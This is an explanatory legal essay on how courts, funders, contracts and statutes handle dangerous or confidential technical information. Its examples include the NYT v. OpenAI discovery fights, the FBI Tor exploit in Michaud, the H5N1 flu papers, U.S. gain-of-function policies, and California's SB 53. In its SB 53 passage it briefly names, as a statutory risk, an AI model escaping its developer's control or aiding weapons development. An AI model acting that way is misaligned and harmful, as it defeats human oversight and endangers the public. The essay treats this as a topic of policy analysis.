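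Another weakness of the New York order as a model for dangerous information is that it does not list danger to strangers as a ground for restricting material. A party may restrict material only if the law already limits its disclosure, or if disclosure would harm the party's own interests or those of someone to whom it owes a duty of confidentiality. A company would therefore have to describe a hazard as a harm to its business, find a law that restricts the material, or ask the judge for different terms.

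Judges can set terms for who may see a technical secret. In *Curling v. Raffensperger*, a suit over Georgia's voting machines, the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman examined a machine for the plaintiffs and found serious flaws. Judge Amy Totenberg sealed his report in 2021 because it could have helped someone tamper with an election. But the seal also kept the report from people who could get the machines fixed. In early 2022, at Halderman's urging, Totenberg let the federal cybersecurity agency see it. The agency confirmed nine vulnerabilities and published a warning that June, and a redacted version of the report became public a year later. Controlled access worked fairly well in this case, but only once the agency had the report.

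### Where the arrangement has failed

When inspectors work on the owner's machine, the owner has some control over their work. In 2024 the news organisations' lawyers lost search results they had saved on a computer provided by OpenAI. OpenAI blamed a configuration change the lawyers had requested. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it maintains that no data was lost and that the lawyers only needed to run the searches again. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, the lawyers said they had to recreate the work from scratch, using considerable staff and computer time.

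Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company says about its own systems. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for what they called two years of misrepresentations about its ability to search its training data and logs. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that they relied on a recent deposition (sworn testimony before trial) in which an OpenAI employee allegedly contradicted the company's earlier statements.

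Secrecy gets harder to keep as a case moves towards trial. The public has a presumptive right to see how courts reach their decisions, and that right extends to documents the parties exchanged in private once a lawyer relies on them in an important motion. Under the New York order, Wang may refuse to seal a document even if its owner has labelled it confidential. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that in September 2026 the court unsealed messages in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products.

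A document unsealed in one case can also lead to demands in another. *New York Times, Authors Seek OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the newspapers and authors learned that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept a journal only when a different court unsealed papers in a suit by Elon Musk. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of it. This openness is healthy when the secret is merely embarrassing, but a company with a hazardous file has to consider, before it produces anything, whether the file might become an exhibit.

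### Twenty million conversations

The dispute over ChatGPT's logs raised the question of how far a court will protect people who are not parties to a case. The news organisations first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and agreed in 2025 to work with 20 million. OpenAI used a program to remove names, contact details and other identifiers from the sample. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had to produce the whole sample or only the relevant part.

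OpenAI wanted to search the sample for passages that matched the plaintiffs' articles, produce only those conversations, and supply statistics without the text for the rest. It said the plaintiffs and their expert had estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations would be relevant, or roughly 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI (2025) argued that removing a name does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. It also complained that the court had protected the *Times*'s own chat logs from disclosure but not those of users who had "no role or stake" in the dispute.

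Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. She reasoned that even conversations unrelated to the news could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance. Three protections had persuaded Wang: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifiers and the existing protective order. Stein also held that a judge need not choose the least burdensome form of discovery, according to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

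OpenAI complied, under access controls meant to stop the *Times* from copying irrelevant conversations. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, which predate its filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The rulings offer only partial support to anyone who hopes to use Rule 26 against a hazardous disclosure. Wang weighed outsiders' interests as part of proportionality, and a company could ask a judge to weigh danger to outsiders in the same way. But the outsiders' interests did not prevail, and the only party arguing for them was a company that had its own reasons to resist. There is also no obvious equivalent to removing identifiers for a dangerous design, which, like a flood map, is hard to redact.

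The National Law Review also points out that a company offering to run the searches itself keeps control of the tools, so its opponent can't verify that the results are complete. A litigant could raise the same objection if an AI company offered to run tests on model weights instead of handing them over.

### Criminal trials and *United States v. Michaud*

A criminal defendant may go to prison without the evidence they ask for. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and the federal rules of criminal procedure also require them to let the defence inspect items in the government's possession that are "material to preparing the defense". The government can ask a judge to limit this for good cause, and judges recognise a qualified privilege for sensitive police techniques. But if the defence really needs the evidence, the government may have to either reveal the secret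 or drop the case.

*United States v. Michaud* began with Playpen, a website that distributed images of child sexual abuse. Visitors reached it through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address by relaying traffic through other people's computers. The FBI seized the site's server in February 2015 and kept the site running for about two weeks. During that time, agents used a flaw in the Tor browser to plant code on visitors' computers, and the code sent the visitors' real addresses to the FBI. One address led agents to Jay Michaud, a school district employee in Washington State.

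Michaud's lawyers asked for all the code, including the exploit, the part that used the browser's flaw. The FBI provided other parts but withheld the exploit. An agent compared the exploit to the way someone unlocks a front door, and said that knowing it would reveal nothing about what the person did inside the house. A defence expert answered that without the exploit nobody could check whether the FBI had gone further than its warrant allowed, or had left Michaud's computer open to other intruders who could have put files on it.

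Judge Robert Bryan ordered full disclosure in February 2016. The government refused, even under a protective order, and explained its reasons to Bryan in private. Bryan concluded both that the government had good grounds to keep the exploit secret and that Michaud had a right to see it. In May he excluded the evidence that the FBI had obtained through the hack, which was most of the case. The government appealed but dropped the charges in March 2017, saying that it would have to reveal classified information to continue. It reserved the right to charge Michaud again if that changed.

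The exploit was a fairly clear example of dual-use information. The FBI wanted it for other investigations, and a criminal could have used it against anyone with the same browser. Mozilla, whose Firefox browser is the basis of Tor's, asked Bryan to make the government tell it about the flaw before telling the defence, so that it could protect its users. Bryan refused. Prosecutors defended the secrecy on public safety grounds, but it may have left other people exposed to the same attack for longer.

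The outcome in *Michaud* was unusual. Most judges in the other Playpen cases, including the one in *United States v. Matish* in Virginia, refused to order disclosure because they didn't think the exploit would help the defence. Much depends on whether the defence can convince a judge that it needs code it hasn't seen.

### When the government says the evidence is a state secret

In civil cases, the federal government can use a stronger tool, the state secrets privilege, to remove evidence from a lawsuit altogether. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 (CIPA) governs the handling of classified information in criminal cases. Congress passed it partly because some defendants, often former officials, had pressed prosecutors to drop charges by threatening to reveal secrets at trial.

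| Question | State secrets privilege in a civil case | CIPA in a criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Who may invoke it? | Only the federal government, which can step into a suit between private parties | The prosecution. A defendant who plans to reveal classified information must also give notice |
| What must they show? | A reasonable danger that the evidence would expose matters that should stay secret for national security. The head of the department must make the claim personally | For a substitute at trial, that it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence |
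| Who reviews it? | The judge, sometimes without reading the evidence | The judge, usually in a closed hearing. The government can appeal before trial |
| What does the other side still get? | Any evidence that is not privileged | An edited document, a summary or an admission of the relevant facts |
| Who pays for the secrecy? | Usually whoever needed the evidence, most often the plaintiff | The prosecution, which may lose evidence, a charge or the whole case |

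The difference in the last row gives officials different incentives. A prosecutor who withholds too much may lose a conviction and so has a reason to look for a summary the defence can use, whereas a department defending a civil suit may win because it withheld the evidence.

The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on state secrets in civil cases in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians who died asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said that releasing the report would harm national security, and the justices accepted this without reading the report. They reasoned that a judge should not insist on seeing the evidence, even alone, if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger to national security. A litigant's need for the evidence, however great,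 cannot overcome a valid claim of privilege.

The daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report on the internet in 2000. It described poor maintenance, including missing heat shields that might have prevented an engine fire, and contained no details of the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that even ordinary facts about a B-29 might have been sensitive at the time. They may have been, or the Air Force may have wanted to hide its negligence, and the rule in *Reynolds* makes it very hard for a judge to tell which.

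Secrecy sometimes prevents both sides of a contract dispute from recovering money. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, because the work was late, and demanded about $1.35 billion back from the two contractors. They answered that the government had caused the delay by not sharing what it knew about stealth technology. No court could test that defence without exposing military secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court left the parties where they were on the day they went to court, so the contractors kept the money and got nothing more. The justices based this solution on the law on contracts that courts refuse to enforce.

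### Promises to publish and promises to deliver

Contracts can require silence as well as disclosure, and agreements between universities and companies often require some of both. In a typical sponsored research contract, the scientists keep the right to publish, and the company gets a month or two to read the manuscript, remove its own confidential information and file for patents. A university that lets the company veto publication may bring the work under export controls, including the rules on deemed exports.

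A drug company funded a study in which Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared its thyroid drug with cheaper versions. Her contract barred publication without the company's written consent. Dong found that the drugs were equivalent. The company, by then called Boots, attacked the study and threatened to sue, and Dong withdrew the paper in January 1995, shortly before a leading medical journal was due to print it. It appeared in 1997, after public criticism of the company. The article would have endangered no one, and patients and insurers had been paying for a costlier drug than they needed.

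Someone who has promised to deliver technical information may later say that delivery would be dangerous. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, sets out a few situations in which judges excuse a broken promise. If a new law or government order prevents performance, and both sides had assumed that nothing of the kind would happen, the promise no longer binds. A company that complied with the order in good faith need not prove that the order was valid. A temporary ban normally only suspends the duty. If the company took on the risk, for example by guaranteeing that it would get an export licence, it may have to pay damages anyway.

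A company has more difficulty justifying a refusal to deliver technology when no law forbids delivery and it merely believes the technology has become too dangerous to hand over. It must then argue that enforcing the contract would offend public policy. Judges distrust this argument because almost any reluctant seller could make it. The Supreme Court has said that judges must find such a policy in laws and precedents, not in "general considerations of supposed public interests". A statute against helping terrorists would qualify if it fit the facts, but an engineer's sincere alarm about a new capability probably would not, at least until legislators had acted on it.

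The danger may matter more when the judge chooses a remedy. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money, and a judge can decline to order delivery if that would harm the public. A buyer might then receive damages but never get the source code. This seems sensible for hazardous technology, although it doesn't help a buyer who needs the code to keep a hospital's equipment running.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

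The best-known claim that an AI company had promised openness came from Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it. Its founding certificate said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Musk sued in a California court in February 2024, alleging that the founders had agreed to develop AI for humanity's benefit and share the technology openly. Among other things, he asked for an order requiring OpenAI to make its research and technology available to the public.

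OpenAI responded by publishing some of its founders' emails. In January 2016 co-founder Ilya Sutskever had written to Musk and others that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He worried that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind. The "open" in the company's name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share the science. He added that sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

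The email is good evidence that at least two founders did not see openness as an unconditional promise, and that they discussed the hazard long before they had a product to protect. It does not show that the hazard motivated OpenAI's later secrecy, which also protected the company from competitors. Even without the email, the words "when applicable" in the certificate would have made it difficult to prove a strict promise to publish.

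Musk withdrew the first suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. By the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the dispute was mainly about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. Musk claimed that Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. They answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Their lawyers also argued that Musk's donations were unconditional (The Decoder, 2026).

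The jury deliberated for two hours and found on May 18 that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the time limit as three years. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

Time limits for suing are a particular problem when enforcing a promise of openness, because a company can retreat from it gradually. OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019 and offered GPT-3 only through an API from 2020. A donor who sues at the first sign of such a trend may have a weak claim, but may miss the deadline by waiting for a clearer breach.

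Musk said he would appeal and complained that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that the finding left the merits undecided, including whether the founders had made a binding promise and whether the danger Sutskever described could have excused OpenAI from keeping one.

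## Research funders and the H5N1 flu papers

Scientists who accept public money promise to share their work, usually on terms they did not negotiate. A funder rarely has to sue over a broken promise, because the scientist will want another grant. For the same reason, a funder can also press scientists to withhold results. American health officials tried this in 2011, after two research groups they had funded made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets.

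### What funders require

Since 2008, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has required grantees to put their accepted papers in a free public archive. Grantees could at first delay free access for up to a year after publication, but since July 2025 the papers must be free on the day they are published. This duty begins only when a journal accepts a paper, so a scientist who never submits an alarming result to a journal does not break it.

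Since January 2023, NIH has required applicants whose work will generate scientific data to submit a plan for sharing it, and it expects them to share the data by the end of the grant even if no paper has appeared. Applicants can propose limits on sharing for ethical, legal or technical reasons, and NIH decides whether to accept them. In 2011, NIH asked for such plans only from applicants seeking at least $500,000 in a single year.

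Outsiders can't normally enforce these terms or use FOIA to obtain grantees' own files. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama created an exception with a short provision in the 1999 budget law. When it set new pollution limits, the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a Harvard study linking fine airborne particles to early deaths. Industry groups wanted the data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality and would not release it. The Shelby Amendment required the White House budget office to make "all data produced under an award" available through FOIA.

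After many scientists objected, the budget office read the amendment narrowly. Under its 1999 rule, a requester can get a grantee's data only if the findings are public and an agency used them to develop an action with the force of law. The agency must then obtain the data from the grantee, and may charge the requester for doing so. The rule excludes trade secrets, physical samples and private medical information. It does not exclude dangerous data, but this has probably mattered little, because agencies seldom base regulations on experiments that make a virus more dangerous.

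### Two experiments with bird flu

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in 1997. It rarely passes from person to person, but about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections had died by early 2012. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily among mammals. NIH's infectious disease institute funded two groups to find out, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Both used ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research.

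Each group made a virus that travelled through the air between ferrets in separate cages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and the swine flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. It did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's group started from H5N1 and found that a few genetic changes were enough to let it spread this way. Experts who read Fouchier's manuscript disagreed about how deadly the virus was.

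In 2011 Kawaoka submitted a paper to *Nature* and Fouchier submitted one to *Science*. The Congressional Research Service reports that NIH did not realise what the groups had found until they submitted the papers. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, admitted in a letter to a congressman that when NIH approved the projects, it had no procedure for checking whether outside grantees' work might be dual-use. *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012), from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, describes the letter.

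### The request to remove the methods

The government gave both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts in biology, law, security and other fields. Its members unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and journals. On December 20, 2011, NIH announced that the government was also working on a way to give the missing details to people with "a legitimate need".

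The members explained their reasoning the following month in a *Science* article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and feared that a person, organisation or government could use the details to make a similar virus. They also wanted the world to know the basic result, so that health officials could prepare for a natural virus with the same ability. They called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

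The review process was a very weak legal mechanism. The government could ask the board for a review without proving anything, and no court would check the board's advice, but the journals could ignore it. In 2005, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had ignored a similar request from HHS to hold back a mathematical model of a botulinum attack on the milk supply.

This time the editors partly cooperated. Both journals delayed publication and said they would leave out the details if someone found a way to get them to scientists who needed them, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, but the pause lasted about a year.

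### Geneva and the second vote

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva on February 16 and 17 to look for a practical solution. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that 22 experts attended, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, representatives of the institute that had funded them, and experts from countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and shortened versions of the papers. They agreed that the shortened versions were "not viable" and that full disclosure was better for public health. Publication was to wait for a safety review and a plan for explaining the research to the public.

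The NSABB met again in private on March 29 and 30. By then the authors had revised their manuscripts and clarified some of their results. Officials gave the members a classified security briefing and unpublished information about the spread of the virus. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

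All 18 voters had read the same revised manuscript and talked to its author, but the majority and the minority disagreed about basic facts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the majority's view that Fouchier's data were "not immediately enabling", because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the data were "immediately and directly enabling" and that some of these viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain.

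They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority hoped that knowing the mutations would help officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild and choose vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that existing surveillance could not spot such a virus before it spread, and that looking for the laboratory mutations might distract from others that mattered more. The Congressional Research Service points out that there is no accepted method for calculating the probabilities in such a dispute. The board did not say how much weight it gave each consideration.

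The biosecurity board's majority recommended publication partly because they worried that other countries would see the United States as keeping useful health information from them. Michael Osterholm, a dissenting member who directs CIDRAP, complained to NIH afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. NIH disputed this. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported a simpler explanation from Kawaoka, that the researchers had been able to show how little the viruses already circulating would have to change. Both explanations may be partly right.

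HHS accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why controlled access failed

In December the board had recommended a compromise that would make the warning public but give the details only to approved scientists. By March nobody had set up a way to share the details with those scientists. Members who still wanted to restrict Fouchier's details therefore had to accept that the laboratories best placed to use them might not get them either.

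The participants in Geneva had asked who would decide which scientists qualified, what criteria they would use, and how to keep the material secret after sharing it. The potential users worked in human and animal health laboratories around the world, and each new recipient would make a leak more likely. No organisation had the authority to approve them all or to punish a recipient who passed the details on. Creating such an organisation would have required an international agreement, and the papers were already months late.

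Redacting a paper may stop or delay people who lack the expertise to fill the gaps, and repeating the H5N1 work took considerable skill even with the full text. This weakens another argument some participants made, that redaction was pointless because the methods were standard and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. If the missing parts were so easy to reconstruct, it is also less clear why flu laboratories urgently needed them.

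A better objection was that the information had already begun to spread. Fouchier had described the findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and colleagues and reviewers had seen the manuscripts. The Congressional Research Service notes that scientists routinely share early results at seminars and conferences, and that officials may have little hope of retrieving information they later decide to restrict. By contrast, when a judge issues a protective order, the party holding the information has not yet shared it.

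*Nature*'s editors announced that they would no longer consider removing key details from papers or limiting them to selected readers, while *Science*'s editors supported an international system for sharing such details with people who need them. In the document that recommended publication, the NSABB also urged the government to create a controlled-access system quickly, because it expected findings "in the very near future" that should not go to everyone.

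### Which laws stood in the way

Holdren wrote in a letter that officials had found serious legal and procedural hurdles to sharing the full papers only with selected scientists. According to CIDRAP, he discussed export rules in the letter. FOIA, the agreements on sharing virus samples and a presidential directive on research secrecy could also have been obstacles.

FOIA does not appear in the WHO's report or in the board's March findings, so it would be hard to show that it determined the outcome. It could still have made the methods difficult to withhold. NIH had copies of both manuscripts, and a government library of restricted methods would have put more such material in agency files, where anyone could request it. NIH would have needed an exemption to refuse, and none fitted well. The statute on dangerous pathogens protects records of which laboratories hold which pathogens, and a federal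 appeals court held in 1974 that an academic scientist's research plans were not commercial secrets. The Shelby Amendment did not apply, because no agency had used the experiments to make a rule.

Classifying the papers would have solved the FOIA problem. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985, makes classification the proper way to restrict federally funded "fundamental research" on national security grounds, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Agencies may not otherwise restrict how scientists report such work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". An official who thinks an unclassified paper is too dangerous can ask its authors to change it, as HHS did.

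Classification would have been a poor fit for the flu papers. The US government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and Fouchier's data were in a Dutch laboratory. The health officials who most needed the results worked in countries where H5N1 was infecting people, and most of them could never have obtained an American security clearance. NSDD-189 thus left officials to choose between too much secrecy and none. Reagan's advisers intended this because they wanted to protect universities from vague categories in between.

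American export law made it harder for a funding agency to review papers for hazards without imposing much wider restrictions on daily laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service explains that fundamental research is free of American export controls only if the scientists can publish without a government security review. A grant that gave officials the right to check manuscripts could turn an exempt project into a controlled one. The university might then need a licence before a foreign student could work on it, because telling the student about controlled technology counts as a deemed export. The Dutch government separately demanded an export licence for Fouchier's paper.

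The duty to share findings with the countries that supply viruses was weaker than it sounded at the time. The WHO's members adopted a framework in May 2011 that links the sharing of flu samples to the sharing of benefits. It followed a dispute in which Indonesia, the source of Fouchier's original strain, withheld samples because it feared it could not afford vaccines made from them. The WHO warned in December 2011 that the new research must not undermine the framework, but acknowledged that both groups had received their samples before negotiations on the framework began. The specific requirement it cited obliges laboratories to collaborate with scientists in the country of origin and acknowledge them, but not to publish.

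The framework still gave a practical reason to publish in full. If Indonesia or Vietnam decided that Americans and Europeans were withholding the results of research on its viruses, it could stop sending samples, which would weaken flu surveillance everywhere. The European Union's disease agency listed a threat to the framework among the issues at stake and reported the Geneva meeting's view that restricting publication was "undesirable" (ECDC, 2012).

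None of these rules obliged Fouchier or Kawaoka to publish. American law mostly prevented officials from restricting the papers in a useful way, and officials were less willing to try because they feared losing access to viruses.

### From the manuscript to the grant

The government issued a new policy on dual-use research on the day the board's second meeting began. The policy moved the decision to an earlier stage, when a funder has more power and there is less information to withhold. Agencies had to review their projects for work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins that might have any of seven effects, such as making an agent easier to transmit or able to infect new hosts. They then had to work out with the scientist how to reduce the risk.

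The Congressional Research Service reports that NIH found 785 projects involving the listed agents and classed only ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on flu. If measures to reduce the risk were not enough, an agency could request "voluntary redaction" of a paper, classify the research or stop funding it. According to a footnote, restricting publication might have consequences under export law.

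Later policies widened the net.

| Policy | Research covered | Who reviews it | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federally funded work on 15 listed agents that may have one of seven effects | The funding agency | Classify the work or end funding |
| 2014 | The same agents and effects | The scientist's institution, with the agency | End funding, including for other life sciences work at the institution |
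| 2017 | Proposals likely to create, transfer or use enhanced pandemic pathogens | A panel in the funding department, before any award | Refuse funding |
| 2024 | Both kinds of research, with a longer list of agents | The institution and the agency, plus the department for the riskiest work | Refuse or end funding |
| 2026 | Work with any biological agent | The institution, the agency and a single independent body | A ban on funding the work, and up to five years without federal life sciences money for violators |

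In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for certain experiments on the flu, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after HHS set up a review procedure under a policy issued that year.

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined as work that could cause disease by making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also required the office to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research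 and Laboratory Biosafety*. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff received the 2024 policy, describe that policy as "quickly rescinded".

### The ban of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all four earlier policies on July 20, more than ten months late. Its list of seven effects closely resembles the one from 2012, when an agency had to consider precautions if research matched the list. Now an agency may not fund work that aims to produce one of these effects, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Fouchier and Kawaoka made flu viruses more transmissible between mammals, so NIH probably could not fund either experiment today.

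A scientist who applies for a grant must state in writing whether the proposal falls under the policy. If it might, the scientist and a university committee assess its risks and benefits, and the independent body advises the agency, normally within 90 days. The policy sets out no appeal. It requires agencies to make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. That law lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and provides for triple damages, so a careless statement about risk could be very expensive.

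The harmful consequences considered under the policy "could include an information hazard", so a reviewer may recommend against a project partly because its results would be dangerous to publish. This is an extreme form of withholding hazardous information, since the information is never produced. It avoids the problem of sharing details with some people and not others, which defeated the 2011 plan, but it also deprives everyone of the knowledge.

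For work that agencies do fund, the policy is vaguer about papers. It requires a plan that may include warning journals before submission and other "information sharing management". If a journal asks, authors must disclose any information controls attached to their grant, and editors "could consider" a stricter review. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, states that the policy is not meant to impede publication of basic or applied research. The policy does not mention NSDD-189, and the export regulations still apply. If an agency used these clauses to control what a grantee published, the university could lose its export exemption in the way the Congressional Research Service described in 2013.

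The ban does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern is involved. The policy does apply if a scientist proposes to make the resulting agent in a laboratory. Someone could therefore publish a dangerous design without breaking the policy, which is odd given that it recognises information hazards. The White House science office is to convene a group to follow developments in the use of AI in biology.

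### An order to publish data and models

On May 23, 2025, less than three weeks after the order on biological research, Trump signed another, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires agencies to publish the data behind scientific information that will clearly and substantially affect important public policies or private decisions. They must also publish the models they used to produce that information, with any source code. These models include simulations of an epidemic or the climate.

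The duty applies "except as prohibited by law" and must be consistent with policies that protect "national security or sensitive personal or confidential business information". The order also excludes "risk models used to guide agency enforcement actions or select enforcement targets". It has no exception for public safety, so an official who feared misuse of an epidemic model would have to cite national security or find a law that forbids release.

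The two orders rarely conflict in practice, since the openness order covers what agencies hold and the biological order mainly covers work they pay others to do. They could conflict over a study that an agency both funds and relies on. Officials could probably use the national security exception to apply the stricter policy, but they would have to make that decision themselves. Neither order gives an outsider a right to sue.

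### The virologists and the biosecurity specialists

Virologists defend these experiments mainly by arguing that similar mutations already occur in nature. Wendy Barclay of Imperial College London argues in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research* that tracing the steps by which an animal virus could adapt to people helps health authorities prepare. Barclay accepts that the work carries security risks and wants international rules for it. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the 2026 policy would shut down research the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should instead fund safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

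Many biosecurity specialists doubt that the benefits justify the risks. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated that ten laboratories doing such work for a decade, at American safety standards, would have a nearly 20 percent chance of at least one laboratory infection, which might then start an outbreak. They argued that safer methods, such as studying parts of a virus or strains that cannot spread, could answer many of the same questions. Fouchier later published a far lower estimate of the risk. Neither side had much data on accidents with such viruses, so both estimates depend heavily on assumptions.

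Critics of the research often conflate two separate dangers. The virus stored in Rotterdam could escape, or a reader could copy the published experiment. Safer laboratories address only the first danger, and removing the methods from a paper addresses only the second. Refusing to fund the work addresses both, which helps explain why the government chose that approach, but it affects only research that depends on government money. Federal agencies funded a little over half of American basic research when the Congressional Research Service examined the question in 2013, and foreign laboratories can find other funders.

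Some people who wanted tighter rules are unhappy with the new ones. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports a fear that the vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), cites Lipsitch's worry that the policy could be too lax or too strict. It also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who thinks the policy will discourage all research on infectious disease.

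The early evidence gives Gronvall some support. When the policy came out, NIH kept the projects it had already paused on hold until its own guidance was ready, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). 虎嗅网 reports that there were 40 such projects and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

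## Reporting duties to regulators, the public and investors

A funder can set terms only for people who want its money, and the companies that build the largest AI models mostly pay for their own research. Legislators have therefore had to pass laws to require disclosure. Because the drafters expected some of the information to be dangerous, the laws also specify what a company may leave out and who may read the rest.

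### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

The Act is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source such as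 a library book, but availability from another general-purpose AI model, such as a competitor's chatbot, does not count.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also follow the framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers need only cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which leaves them a lot of choice about what to include even before they redact anything.

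The Act allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The public safety ground lets developers withhold information because it is hazardous, and unlike FOIA's exemption for records that could endanger someone's life, it does not depend on a law enforcement purpose. The published document must describe the character and justification of each redaction, and the developer must keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer may shorten the description if a fuller one would reveal what the redaction protects.

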